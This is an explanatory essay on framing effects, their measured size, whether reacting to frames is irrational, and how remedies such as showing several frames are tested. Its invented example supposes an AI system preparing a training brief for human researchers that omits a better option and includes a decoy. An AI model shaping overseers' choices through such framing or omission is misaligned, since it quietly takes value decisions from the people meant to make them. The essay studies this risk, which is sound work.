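# Remedies for framing effects in prepared decisions, and how well they work

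## What is framing, and what changes when someone else prepares the choice?

A framing effect is a change in what people choose caused by a change in how the options are described. Psychologists began to study such effects systematically in the early 1980s, mostly by giving people short written problems, and have since reported them in medicine, negotiation, voting, gambling and consumer choice. These effects matter in practice because people often choose among options that someone else has selected and described. A patient hears about two treatments from a surgeon, a minister reads a memo with three recommendations, and a researcher looks over training methods that an AI system has proposed.

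### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. A group of 152 read that "200 people will be saved" under Program A, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of them, 72% chose A. Another 155 read the same story but chose between Program C, under which "400 people will die", and Program D, which had a one-in-three chance that "nobody will die" and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

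But A and C are the same programme, since if 200 of 600 people live then 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. Support for the same programme changed by 50 percentage points because it was described by the number of deaths instead of the number of people saved. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. The older theory, expected utility, has a rational chooser weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. Prospect theory departs from this in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before: the step from winning $10 to winning $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and likewise for losses.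 People also replace the probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. A prospect that offers a gain x with probability p and a loss y with probability q then has the overall value

w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y)

where v is the S-shaped value function, concave for gains and convex for losses.

A rough calculation shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for deaths, and leave the probabilities as they are. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure programme scores higher. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths scores about −16.3, so the gamble scores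 higher. Underweighting the probabilities strengthens both preferences. Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but this plays no part here because all the outcomes in each version lie on one side of the reference point. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths, and the word "die" encourages them to start from none. Both starting points are sensible, and the writer chooses which one to use.

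A writer controls whether decisions are presented separately or combined, as well as how they are worded. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions on one page. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. In all, 73% chose both of these options, and only 3% chose both alternatives. The popular pair combines to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair combines to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the combined bets side by side, all of them chose the better one. The first group had all the information, and the instructions even encouraged them to consider both decisions together, but they treated the decisions separately.

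### Kinds of frame, and the list itself

The disease problem uses equivalence frames, which are different descriptions of the same facts. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy described as supported by two-thirds of voters or opposed by one-third. Equivalence frames can also differ in unit, as when a journalist gives a number per day or per year, or a price in cents or in dollars. Emphasis frames stress one consideration over others, so they present different facts. A politician talking about families losing their homes can focus on children who no longer have a safe place to sleep, or on what shelters cost the public. Someone who hears the speech about shelters learns something that the speech about children leaves out, and may reasonably come to a different view. Experiments in political communication have mostly tested emphasis frames (about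 nine in ten of the frames, Brugman reports), whereas psychologists have leaned more towards equivalence frames, so findings about "framing" from the two fields often concern different kinds of frame.

Psychologists commonly sort equivalence frames by what the wording describes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) uses three categories. Risky framing covers choices between a sure thing and a gamble, such as the disease problem. Attribute framing covers descriptions of a single property. For example, people rate ground beef as tastier when the label reads 75% lean than when it reads 25% fat. Goal framing covers messages that urge people to do something by describing either the benefit of doing it or the loss from not doing it.

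Framing concerns how a writer describes the options, which is separate from which options appear. The option set is the list of alternatives before the chooser, and an option-set effect is a change in choice that comes from adding, removing or reordering alternatives while leaving every description unchanged. Omission is the simplest case, since nobody can pick a missing option and few readers will notice that it is missing. A decoy is an option that almost nobody wants, plainly worse than one of its rivals but not plainly worse than the others. Its presence makes that one rival look good. Order matters when people favour whatever they see first or judge later items against earlier ones. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, and people tend to leave it in place.

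The answer options in a survey can change what people report about themselves. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated an old survey experiment on television. Some respondents chose from a scale running from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than two and a half hours", while others had a scale that began at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people given the first scale reported watching more than two and a half hours. Question order also affected answers. People were more willing to let reporters from an unfriendly country into their own if they had first been asked whether that country should admit reporters from theirs.

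### How large the effects are

Researchers compare such results with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a d of 0.5 means, by the usual conversion, that about 61% choose a given option under one wording and 39% under the other.

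The broadest estimate for moral questions comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral problem. When different groups saw each wording, the pooled effect was d = 0.50. The effect was slightly smaller for problems without lives at stake (0.43) than for those with lives at stake (0.51), but that difference could easily be chance.

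That figure is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects and a cluster of results just past the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. To correct for this, they added 93 hypothetical results to make the distribution symmetrical, and the estimate fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45% in the terms used above. The correction is a guess, because nobody has seen the missing studies. The 2014 replication by Klein and colleagues is a better check on the disease problem, because it used a single script for all 36 samples (6,344 people) and reported every sample. It found d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and the effect varied from place to place no more than chance would predict. The effect held up well by the standards of the field. When *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues,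 2018) repeated 28 other published findings, the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

Another worry was that the effect in the disease problem depends on readers taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reported that the effect holds when the text puts "exactly" before the numbers. It seems fair, then, to put the effect at about 0.6 for the disease problem and between 0.2 and 0.5 for moral wording in general. Attribute framing may be near the bottom of that range, since Piñon and Gambara, who did not correct for missing studies, found 0.26 for it and 0.44 each for risky and goal framing.

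Studies in health care have found much smaller effects. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words* pooled 35 studies with 16,342 people. Across 16 comparisons of gain and loss messages, the standardised difference in behaviour (which reads like d) was 0.06, with a margin of error that includes zero. Wording influenced opinion somewhat more, with loss messages making screening seem more effective by 0.30. The evidence was mostly of low quality, and the literature search ended in October 2007. The reviewers looked for studies of health professionals and policy makers but found none.

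These results are compatible with the moral-judgement studies because the outcomes differ. Whether a woman turns up for a mammogram depends on her doctor, her fears and her work schedule, and the phrasing of a leaflet is one weak influence among many. A person who reads a vignette and ticks a box has only the text to rely on. Someone who approves a recommendation at the end of a briefing paper seems more like the vignette reader, though few experiments have tested people in that position.

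### Prepared decisions

In a prepared decision, one party, the preparer, writes the options and the brief, and another, the decider, chooses. A doctor who sets out treatments for a patient is a preparer. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave Princeton students a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, and 27% chose radiation after reading survival rates, against 51% after reading mortality rates. A patient in such a case chooses freely, but the doctor's choice of which rates to present has a good deal of influence on the decision.

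A decider can undo some of the preparer's framing. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the frame a person adopts depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on that person's own norms and habits. A careful reader can turn 90% survival into 10% mortality with one subtraction. With more effort, she can also combine two decisions that were presented separately, although most people in the experiment with the paired bets did not. The preparer has far more influence when leaving out an option the reader has never heard of, because she cannot discover it by studying the page.

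The preparer doesn't need to intend any of this. A brief has to put some number first, measure change from some baseline and stop the list somewhere. An honest preparer who makes these choices without thinking about them still steers the decider, and because the decider signs, the decision will be recorded as entirely hers.

### Why alignment research raises the problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of that work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe an example in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model each worked on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried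 again. On seven failures for which experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, though the humans had only one attempt each.

Scores of this kind rest on value choices, even though they look like plain facts. Facts alone cannot settle these choices because they depend on what matters and how much. Humans chose the ten failures in the study. The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. This rule reflects a judgement that lopsided progress should not count. A method also had to leave the model's general ability largely intact, as measured by tests of knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. Neither the ten failures nor the three abilities include needless refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, so someone who cared a great deal about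 it would have designed a different score.

Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and humans refine those methods. In the last step, the humans face a prepared decision because they choose from a list that AI systems drew up. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. They expect agents to make more of these calls as automation advances.

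### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer's model gives deceptive answers in 10% of test conversations and refuses needlessly in 3%. The developer asks an AI system for ways to improve the model, and the system writes a brief with three training options, A, B and C. It also considered a fourth option, D, which would delay release by three months, but left it out of the brief.

| Option | Deceptive answers | Needless refusals | In the brief? |
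|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 3% | yes, as the baseline |
| Training A | 2% | 9% | yes |
| Training B | 5% | 4% | yes |
| Training C | 3% | 10% | yes |
| Training D (three-month delay) | 4% | 3% | no |

The system can describe A as "98% honest" or as "2% deceptive", which are equivalence frames. It can also say, accurately, that A cuts deception by four-fifths, which takes the current model as the reference point. Or it can say that A triples needless refusals, from 3% to 9%. This is just as accurate but concerns a different property, so a brief that leads with it differs in emphasis from one that leads with "98% honest". A decider could find no false statement in either brief and still form a different impression of A from each.

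Option C has more deception and more refusals than A. It also has more refusals than B but less deception, so B is not better than C on both counts. This makes C a decoy for A. A decider who finds it hard to choose between A and B may favor A because the only easy comparison is between A and C, and A is clearly better than C.

A and B are hard to compare because the choice depends on the decider's values. Moving from B to A removes three deceptive answers per hundred conversations and adds five needless refusals, so A is better only for someone who thinks a deceptive answer is at least five-thirds as bad as a needless refusal. If the decider thinks it is twice as bad, the total harm per hundred conversations is equivalent to 13 needless refusals for A, 14 for B and 16 for C, so she picks A. The total for D is 11. She would have preferred D unless avoiding a three-month delay mattered more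 to her than two refusals per hundred conversations, but she never got to consider that tradeoff. A decider who thought deception five times as bad as a needless refusal would have chosen A with or without D on the list, so the omission deprives only some deciders of their preferred option. The omission also distorts the apparent facts. Two of the three listed options at least triple needless refusals, so a reader could easily conclude that making a model more honest requires this, when D more than halves deception without adding any refusals.

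Telling the decider to think harder is unlikely to be enough. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of their participants to justify their choices, and this did not reduce the framing effects. There are four more specific remedies. The preparer can show each option in several frames, giving A's record as both "98% honest" and "2% deceptive", so that no single wording sets the reference point. A consider-the-opposite prompt asks the decider, once she leans towards A, to look for reasons why she might be wrong. With pre-committed criteria, she writes down her standards and their weights before she sees any options, for instance that one deceptive answer is as bad as two needless refusals. Finally, several independently trained AI models can each propose a set of options, in the hope that one will include D if another leaves it out.

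## When is it a mistake to be moved by a frame, and how is a remedy tested?

All four remedies aim to make deciders less sensitive to how a preparer presents a choice. This is worth doing only if reacting to a frame is a mistake or does some other harm. Most psychologists and economists consider it a mistake because it violates the invariance principle, or extensionality, which holds that a person's preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. Tversky and Kahneman thought this rule was so basic that theorists had assumed it without stating it. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff's review of the field, *Framing* (2016), supports them, reporting that none of the classic axiom systems for expected utility lists the rule as an axiom.

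### The principle, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument for invariance has three premises:

1. The two descriptions refer to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities.
2. The decider learns nothing else of relevance from the fact that the preparer chose one description over the other.
3. The decider has a settled preference between the options.

If all three premises hold, she should choose the same option under both descriptions. Textbook versions of the argument usually mention only the first premise, but the psychologists Sher and McKenzie point out in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that the argument needs all three.

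In the disease problem, even the first premise is open to doubt, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, whereas the gamble accounts for everyone. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that an experiment shows nothing about human rationality if its descriptions are not really equivalent. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the effect disappeared when Mandel and another psychologist, Anton Kühberger, specified the sure options completely. But in the Data Colada experiment described earlier, the effect persisted even with the word "exactly". A complete description also mentions both the survivors and the dead, so every reader sees both frames. The effect may have disappeared for that reason, and not because the original wording was ambiguous.

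Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 statement of the principle covers versions "recognized to be equivalent when shown together". Grüne-Yanoff asks whether the experimenter or the decider has to recognise the equivalence. Frisch (1989) asked deciders in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*. She gave 31 psychology students the two versions of nine problems separately, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. In the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% thought that they should. Frisch calls this a true framing effect because people reject the difference once they see it.

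Another problem asked how often the students would play tennis over six months with a painful elbow. Most of them (77%) gave a higher number if they had already paid $300 to join a club, and most also said that the payment ought to matter. Economists say it should not, since the money is gone either way. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect, because people stand by the difference. The study was very small, and answers to the disease problem were on a ten-point scale, so some of the 65% may have shifted by a point at random. But the average answer to the disease problem also moved towards the gamble, from 4.4 to 6.4, which random variation would not produce.

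### What the choice of words tells the listener

Sher and McKenzie asked people to pour half the water from a full glass into an empty one, and then to put the "half-empty glass" at the edge of the table. Both glasses then held the same amount, but most people moved the one that had been full. "Half empty" and "half full" were true of both glasses, though people tend to say "half empty" when the level has dropped. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information-equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. When the listener can learn something, they call it information leakage, and the second premise fails.

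Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. They asked students in San Diego to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. One group read that a player "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots" and rated his value from 0 to 10. Ratings averaged 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed", an ordinary attribute-framing effect (d = 0.81). Another group read the same descriptions but guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that he makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.

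The researchers then gave each guess about the typical player to someone in a final group. Everyone in this group read the same description, that the player made 40% and missed 60%. They rated him higher when the guess came from a "made" reader than when it came from a "missed" reader (5.50 vs. 4.46, d = 0.40). The inferences alone therefore produced a framing effect, but it was only about half as large as the one the wording produced directly.

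If people react to a frame because of what they infer from it, those who already know what is typical should react less. Leong and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 364 people recruited online, who also took a six-question basketball quiz. This time the player made 60% or missed 40% of his free throws, which is very poor for a professional. In their fitted model, the difference between the frames was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 for people who got every question right. The same people also rated a medical treatment that 85% of patients survived or 15% died from, and there the difference was about 2.4 points whatever their quiz score, so general carefulness doesn't explain the result. However, the result is less secure than it looks, because in an unplanned analysis the pattern held only for women, while men showed no framing effect at any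 level of knowledge.

A speaker's choice of frame can reveal an opinion as well as a fact. People are more likely to describe a research team by its failure rate when the team is inept, so a listener who hears about failures can reasonably suspect that the speaker has a low opinion of the team. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats frames as implicit testimony, which a rational listener should take into account like any other testimony.

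This defense of the listener holds only when speakers choose their words in the usual way. The basketball experiment assigned the wordings at random, so readers drew conclusions about typical players from a signal that meant nothing. A preparer who wants a particular answer can exploit the same habit. A decider can therefore reason sensibly from a frame and still be misled, so removing the effect can be worthwhile even when she has made no error. The same reasoning suggests stating the typical value, a simple fix that none of the four remedies quite covers. A decider who reads that a training method leaves a model "2% deceptive" has less to infer from the wording if the brief also gives the rate for comparable models.

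Leakage also complicates Frisch's result. When the students saw both versions of the disease problem together, nobody had chosen one wording over the other, so the wording no longer carried any hint. They could think, without contradiction, that the two versions deserve the same answer and that their earlier reaction to one was reasonable.

### When the decider's values are not settled

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a more radical case, in which people know that two descriptions fit the same act and still value it differently under each. He sets the disease problem aside because people usually don't notice that its descriptions are equivalent, and they change their choices when someone points it out. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter to get a wind for his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will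 to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If o is the outcome, F₁ and F₂ are two ways of framing it, and A is the alternative, the person prefers F₁(o) to A and A to F₂(o). In an ordinary cycle, someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so whatever she picks, there is something she would rather have. Bermúdez thinks quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational because people always evaluate an outcome under some description, and different descriptions draw attention to different reasons.

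He concludes that a good reasoner facing a hard choice about values should take up several frames. She notices the frame she started with, imagines how an opponent would see the matter, and holds both views in mind while comparing the reasons each supplies. In the 1980s the British government introduced a local tax it called the community charge. That name presents the tax as a fee for services, so it seems fair for everyone to pay the same. Critics called it a poll tax, which draws attention to how unfair it is to charge rich and poor alike. These are emphasis frames, and someone who has considered only one of them has missed part of the question.

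Several philosophers and economists accept much of this advice but reject the logic behind it. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, argues that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when all else is equal. A person who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without contradicting herself. On this reading, Agamemnon has two conflicting general preferences and must still work out which matters more here, however he describes the act. Zultan and a co-author (2022) similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, adds that Agamemnon knows both descriptions fit a single outcome, so he can think about that outcome neutrally.

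These replies seem right about the logic. Agamemnon has to do one thing or the other, and his two preferences only explain why the decision is hard. But the replies don't refute the practical advice, and Lau himself thinks techniques like Bermúdez's can make public argument more rational.

Sher and McKenzie reach a similar conclusion to Bermúdez's by dropping the third premise instead. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete: of any two options, either one is better for the person or they are exactly equal. This would require everyone to have an exact price for everything. In practice, someone may feel that a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having a more precise view. Preferences can also be incomplete because values conflict. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man is torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He ranks the options one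 way as a son and the other way as a citizen, and he has no higher principle to reconcile the two rankings.

If neither of two options is better than the other, it is not a mistake to pick one under one description and the other under a different description. A choice is a mistake only if another option on the list is definitely better. This standard applies to single choices, but a series of acceptable choices can still lose money. Someone who buys a mug for $9 under one description and sells it for $6 under another has lost $3, even though each trade was acceptable on its own.

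Unsettled values may even explain the disease problem. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that reversals in many classic experiments could rest on moral reasons. Grüne-Yanoff describes how this might work, following a model by Natalie Gold and Christian List. The "saved" wording makes a reader think it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, while the "die" wording makes her think it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. She may sincerely hold both views, and the wording determines which occurs to her first.

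The invented brief on training methods shows why this matters for a prepared decision. Suppose the decider is sure only that a deceptive answer is between one and three times as bad as a needless refusal. A overtakes B at five-thirds, which is within that range, so her values don't settle the choice between them and she can pick either without error. Picking C, the decoy, would still be an error. But if she picks A only because the brief called it "98% honest", the preparer has in effect decided how bad deception is, even though she has done nothing wrong on the most permissive view of framing.

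### Measuring what a remedy does

Researchers who test a remedy commonly use two measures of how much the frame still affects choices. The first-frame gap is the difference in choice rates between people who saw one frame first and people who saw the other first. The consistency rate is the share of people who choose the same option under both frames. The remedy's effect is the first-frame gap without the remedy minus the gap with it.

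Suppose researchers give the choice between A and B to four randomly assigned groups. Two groups get no remedy and each see only one frame. The other two get a remedy, such as seeing both frames in opposite orders.

| | "98% honest" first | "2% deceptive" first | First-frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70% choose A | 40% choose A | 30 points |
| With remedy | 60% choose A | 50% choose A | 10 points |

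The gap falls from 30 points to 10, so the remedy's effect is 20 points. Overall support for A is 55% in both rows, so the remedy hasn't pushed people towards either option. The gap alone wouldn't show this, because choice rates of 90% and 80% would also leave a gap of 10 points while raising support for A by 30. Even a remedy that confused people so badly that they chose at random would close the gap completely.

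The consistency rate is easier to misread. Suppose each person chooses after seeing one frame, then chooses again after seeing the other. Of the people who see "98% honest" first, 70% choose A, compared with 40% of those who see "2% deceptive" first. If everyone then repeats their first answer, whether to save effort or to avoid looking fickle, the consistency rate is 100%. The gap between the groups is still 30 points, because the first frame influenced their choices. The rate can also be high because one option is popular. If 90% of people choose A each time and their two answers are independent, the expected consistency rate is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

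### Why it takes so many people

Detecting that a remedy shrinks a framing effect takes far more participants than detecting the effect. Each choice rate p in a group of n people comes with a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, and when researchers subtract one rate from another the variances add. A gap involves two rates, and a remedy's effect involves four. The effect is also usually smaller than the original gap, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of what the researchers are looking for. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

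n = 7.85 × (sum of the p(1 − p) terms) / d²

people. The 30-point gap in the table needs about 40 people per group, or 80 in all. The fall from 30 points to 10 needs about 185 per group, or 740 in all, which is roughly nine times as many. If the remedy only halved the gap, the study would need about 1,300 people.

A small study can therefore look convincing when it isn't. With 40 people in each of the four groups and exactly the rates in the table, the gap is clearly significant without the remedy (p is about 0.005) but not with it (p is about 0.37). But the remedy's estimated effect of 20 points has a margin of error of about 30 points on either side, so the data fit a remedy that does nothing or makes matters slightly worse.

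Leong and colleagues had the same problem in the basketball experiment. The effect fell from d = 0.81 among people who saw the different wordings to 0.40 among people who saw only the guesses, but with 268 people in the comparison, that difference was not significant (p = 0.40). They could not tell whether inference accounts for all of the framing effect or about half.

### Judging a choice that has no right answer

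If a decider were estimating how often a model deceives its users, researchers could check whether a remedy brought her closer to the true figure. A value choice has no answer key, so they have to judge the remedy indirectly, with three tests:

1. Does the choice stop moving with the frame?
2. Does it match what the decider says she values when asked separately?
3. Are the options she would have wanted on the list?

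The first-frame gap measures whether the frame people saw first affected their choices, but not whether they chose something they care about. Choosing by coin toss would also produce a small gap.

To compare a choice with the decider's values, researchers have to ask her about those values at another time and without the brief. They might ask how many needless refusals are as bad as one deceptive answer. If she says two, choosing B over A goes against her stated values. If she says "between one and three", both A and B fit and only C does not, so the test should allow for ranges. But the question can have its own frame. Grüne-Yanoff describes experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people's preferences between the same gambles reversed depending on how the researchers elicited them. Asking in more than one way helps, because an answer that changes with the method is a sign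 that the value isn't settled.

Testing whether the list left out a better option needs a different procedure, because a decision-maker can choose A under every wording, in line with her stated values, and still have missed D, the option with the three-month delay. Researchers can show people the omitted options after they have chosen and count how many switch. The longer list may also leave out good options, so a low count is weak evidence that nothing better was missing.

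## Does showing each option in several frames help?

Of the four remedies, showing each option in several frames requires the least effort from the decider. The preparer puts "98% honest" and "2% deceptive" side by side, and the decider reads one extra phrase. The preparer hopes she will see that both phrases describe the same record and base her choice on that record, whichever phrase she read first.

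Most of Frisch's students who saw both versions of the disease problem agreed that they deserved the same answer. Combining the two versions into a single view seems to be harder. LeBoeuf and Shafir, drawing on Kahneman and Tversky, write that people who know both frames usually fail to merge them and feel the pull of each in turn. They compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see in either of two orientations but never both at once. Someone in that state may simply repeat their first answer, so the rate of consistent answers alone can't show that the remedy works. A good test has to vary which frame people see first, and many tests do not.

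### Survival and mortality rates together

Several of the tests come from medicine. The choice between surgery and radiation that LeBoeuf and Shafir gave their students came from a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues. In 1988 McNeil and colleagues tried scenarios that combined the two frames, and according to LeBoeuf and Shafir, this had some success in avoiding the framing effect.

Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, asked 420 first-year medical students in China to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer, and 404 gave usable answers. Of every 100 surgical patients, 50 survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients survived the treatment, but 20 were alive after five years. Some students read how many patients live, some how many die, and some both. About half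 chose for themselves and the rest advised a patient. They answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery).

| Average answer | Lives only | Lives and deaths | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |

Across both roles, students who read the combined description leaned significantly more towards surgery than those who read only about deaths (p = .001), but did not differ significantly from those who read only about lives (p = .20). The data are too weak to conclude that the combined description works like the lives-only one. Its average lies about three-quarters of the way from the deaths-only average to the lives-only one, but with 130 to 143 students per version, the margin of error includes the midpoint.

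The combined text also began with the patients who live through the treatment and ended with those still alive after five years. A student who gave most weight to the first or last thing she read would lean towards the survival version without merging the two frames. Peng and colleagues tested only this order. Their paper also reports the interaction between role and frame as significant in the abstract but non-significant in the results section, so the apparent finding that frames swayed only the students who were giving advice is shaky.

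Two other studies support their main point. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Armstrong and colleagues showed people survival curves, mortality curves or both. Those who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than either other group. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020), a review of 28 studies, reports a similar result from O'Connor in 1989. People who read only about the probability of dying found a toxic but more effective treatment less attractive than did people who read about survival or both.

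In all three experiments, adding survival rates to mortality rates changed people's judgements, but adding mortality rates to survival rates made little difference. If this pattern is general, showing both rates protects a decision-maker from a preparer who writes only about deaths, but does little against one who writes only about survivors. The results don't show that the survival version leads to better judgements, because these choices have no right answer to compare them with.

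A study by Chao and colleagues (2003), also in van de Water's review, is the best medical evidence that extra frames can close the gap between people first shown different ones. People considered adding chemotherapy to surgery and read its benefit in one of four formats. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 15% to 12%, for instance, a doctor can say that it cuts the risk by a fifth, that it cuts the risk by 3 percentage points, that survival rises from 85% to 88%, or that 33 patients must take it for one to benefit. Those who read the relative reduction ("a fifth") were more likely to endorse chemotherapy. When everyone then saw all four formats, the groups no longer differed significantly.

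But people rated the four formats together as more confusing than any one alone. The formats are also not quite equivalent. "A fifth" leaves out the size of the original risk, so some of the improvement may come from supplying that fact and not from the extra wording. Van de Water and colleagues rate the methods of both O'Connor's and Chao's studies as low in quality. Patients may not want the remedy either. In an interview study, 25 of 26 people preferred the positive framing and one preferred the mixture.

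### Answering the same problem twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study is more informative than these because it varied the order of the frames and recorded each person's first answer. They paid 292 Princeton undergraduates to answer both versions of two problems in an hour-long questionnaire. The versions of the disease problem came about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between, and the programmes had new names the second time (A and B became Omega and Gamma) so that students would not recognise them by their labels. Random assignment determined whether a student began with lives saved or lives lost. The other problem was an election between Frank and Carl. Their policies were the same in both versions, but the candidate who represented the status quo changed. These versions came about 25 minutes apart.

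In the disease problem, 72% of the students chose the same programme both times, but many of them may have been repeating an answer that the first wording produced. In their first answers, only 25% of those who saw the lives-saved wording first chose the gamble, against 57% of those who saw the lives-lost wording first.

| | Disease problem | Election problem |
|---|---|---|
| First-frame gap in first answers | 32 points | 16 points |
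| Chose the same option twice | 72% | 62% |
| Switched in the direction of the frames | 21% | 22% |
| Switched against the frames | 7% | 16% |
| First-frame gap in second answers (estimate) | 4 points | 5 points |

The last row is estimated from the others. In the disease problem, students who switched in the direction the frames favoured outnumbered those who switched against it by 14 percentage points. Half the students began with each version, so the two groups moved towards each other by an average of 14 points each, closing 28 points of the 32-point gap. With roughly 145 students in each group, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

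The 4-point gap does not show that the students formed a single view, even though it looks like success on the measure described earlier. Two opposite pulls would produce the same gap. Suppose that 56% of the students repeated their first answer, and the other 44% forgot the first version and reacted to the second as a newcomer would. Nobody would have merged the two frames, yet the gap in second answers would be 4 points and the consistency rate about 77%, not far from the 72% that LeBoeuf and Shafir observed. (This explanation fits the election problem badly, because it predicts 83% consistency there, whereas many students switched against the frames, perhaps because they didn't much care who won.) If something like this is going on, the average over many people is balanced, but each person's choice still depends on which frame she saw first and whether she remembered it.

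More thoughtful people did no better on first answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of high scorers answered both versions consistently, compared with 65% of low scorers. But the first frame swayed both groups equally, as it had in the earlier study where asking for reasons did not help. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore call the high scorers' consistency "an artifact of sorts". The high scorers were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before and matching their earlier answer. That advantage depends on memory, since need for cognition no longer predicted who was consistent when Levin and colleagues separated the two versions by a week.

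### Both frames on one page

A brief that shows each option in several frames would normally put those frames together. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a conference poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports the largest test of that layout. Its 1,846 participants answered both frames of 12 problems over two sessions at least 24 hours apart. The problems covered six types of effect, including choices between a sure thing and a gamble, decoys, and positive or negative labels. In one problem, people rated the health of a man who loves desserts and was described as getting either 80% of his calories from other foods or 20% from desserts. Some participants saw one frame of every problem in each session. The others saw both frames of half the problems together in each session. Lawson and colleagues also pushed some people to answer fast and others to answer slowly.

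Showing both frames at once raised consistency (p < .001), but slowing people down did not raise it compared with leaving them alone. Lawson and colleagues ran a separate study to find out where the extra consistency came from. Both versions of a risky choice appeared on the same page, and only their order varied. People who read the gain version first shifted towards the sure option under both versions. They formed an impression from the first description and matched their second answer to it. Lawson and colleagues conclude that the layout does not seem to produce any deep consistency.

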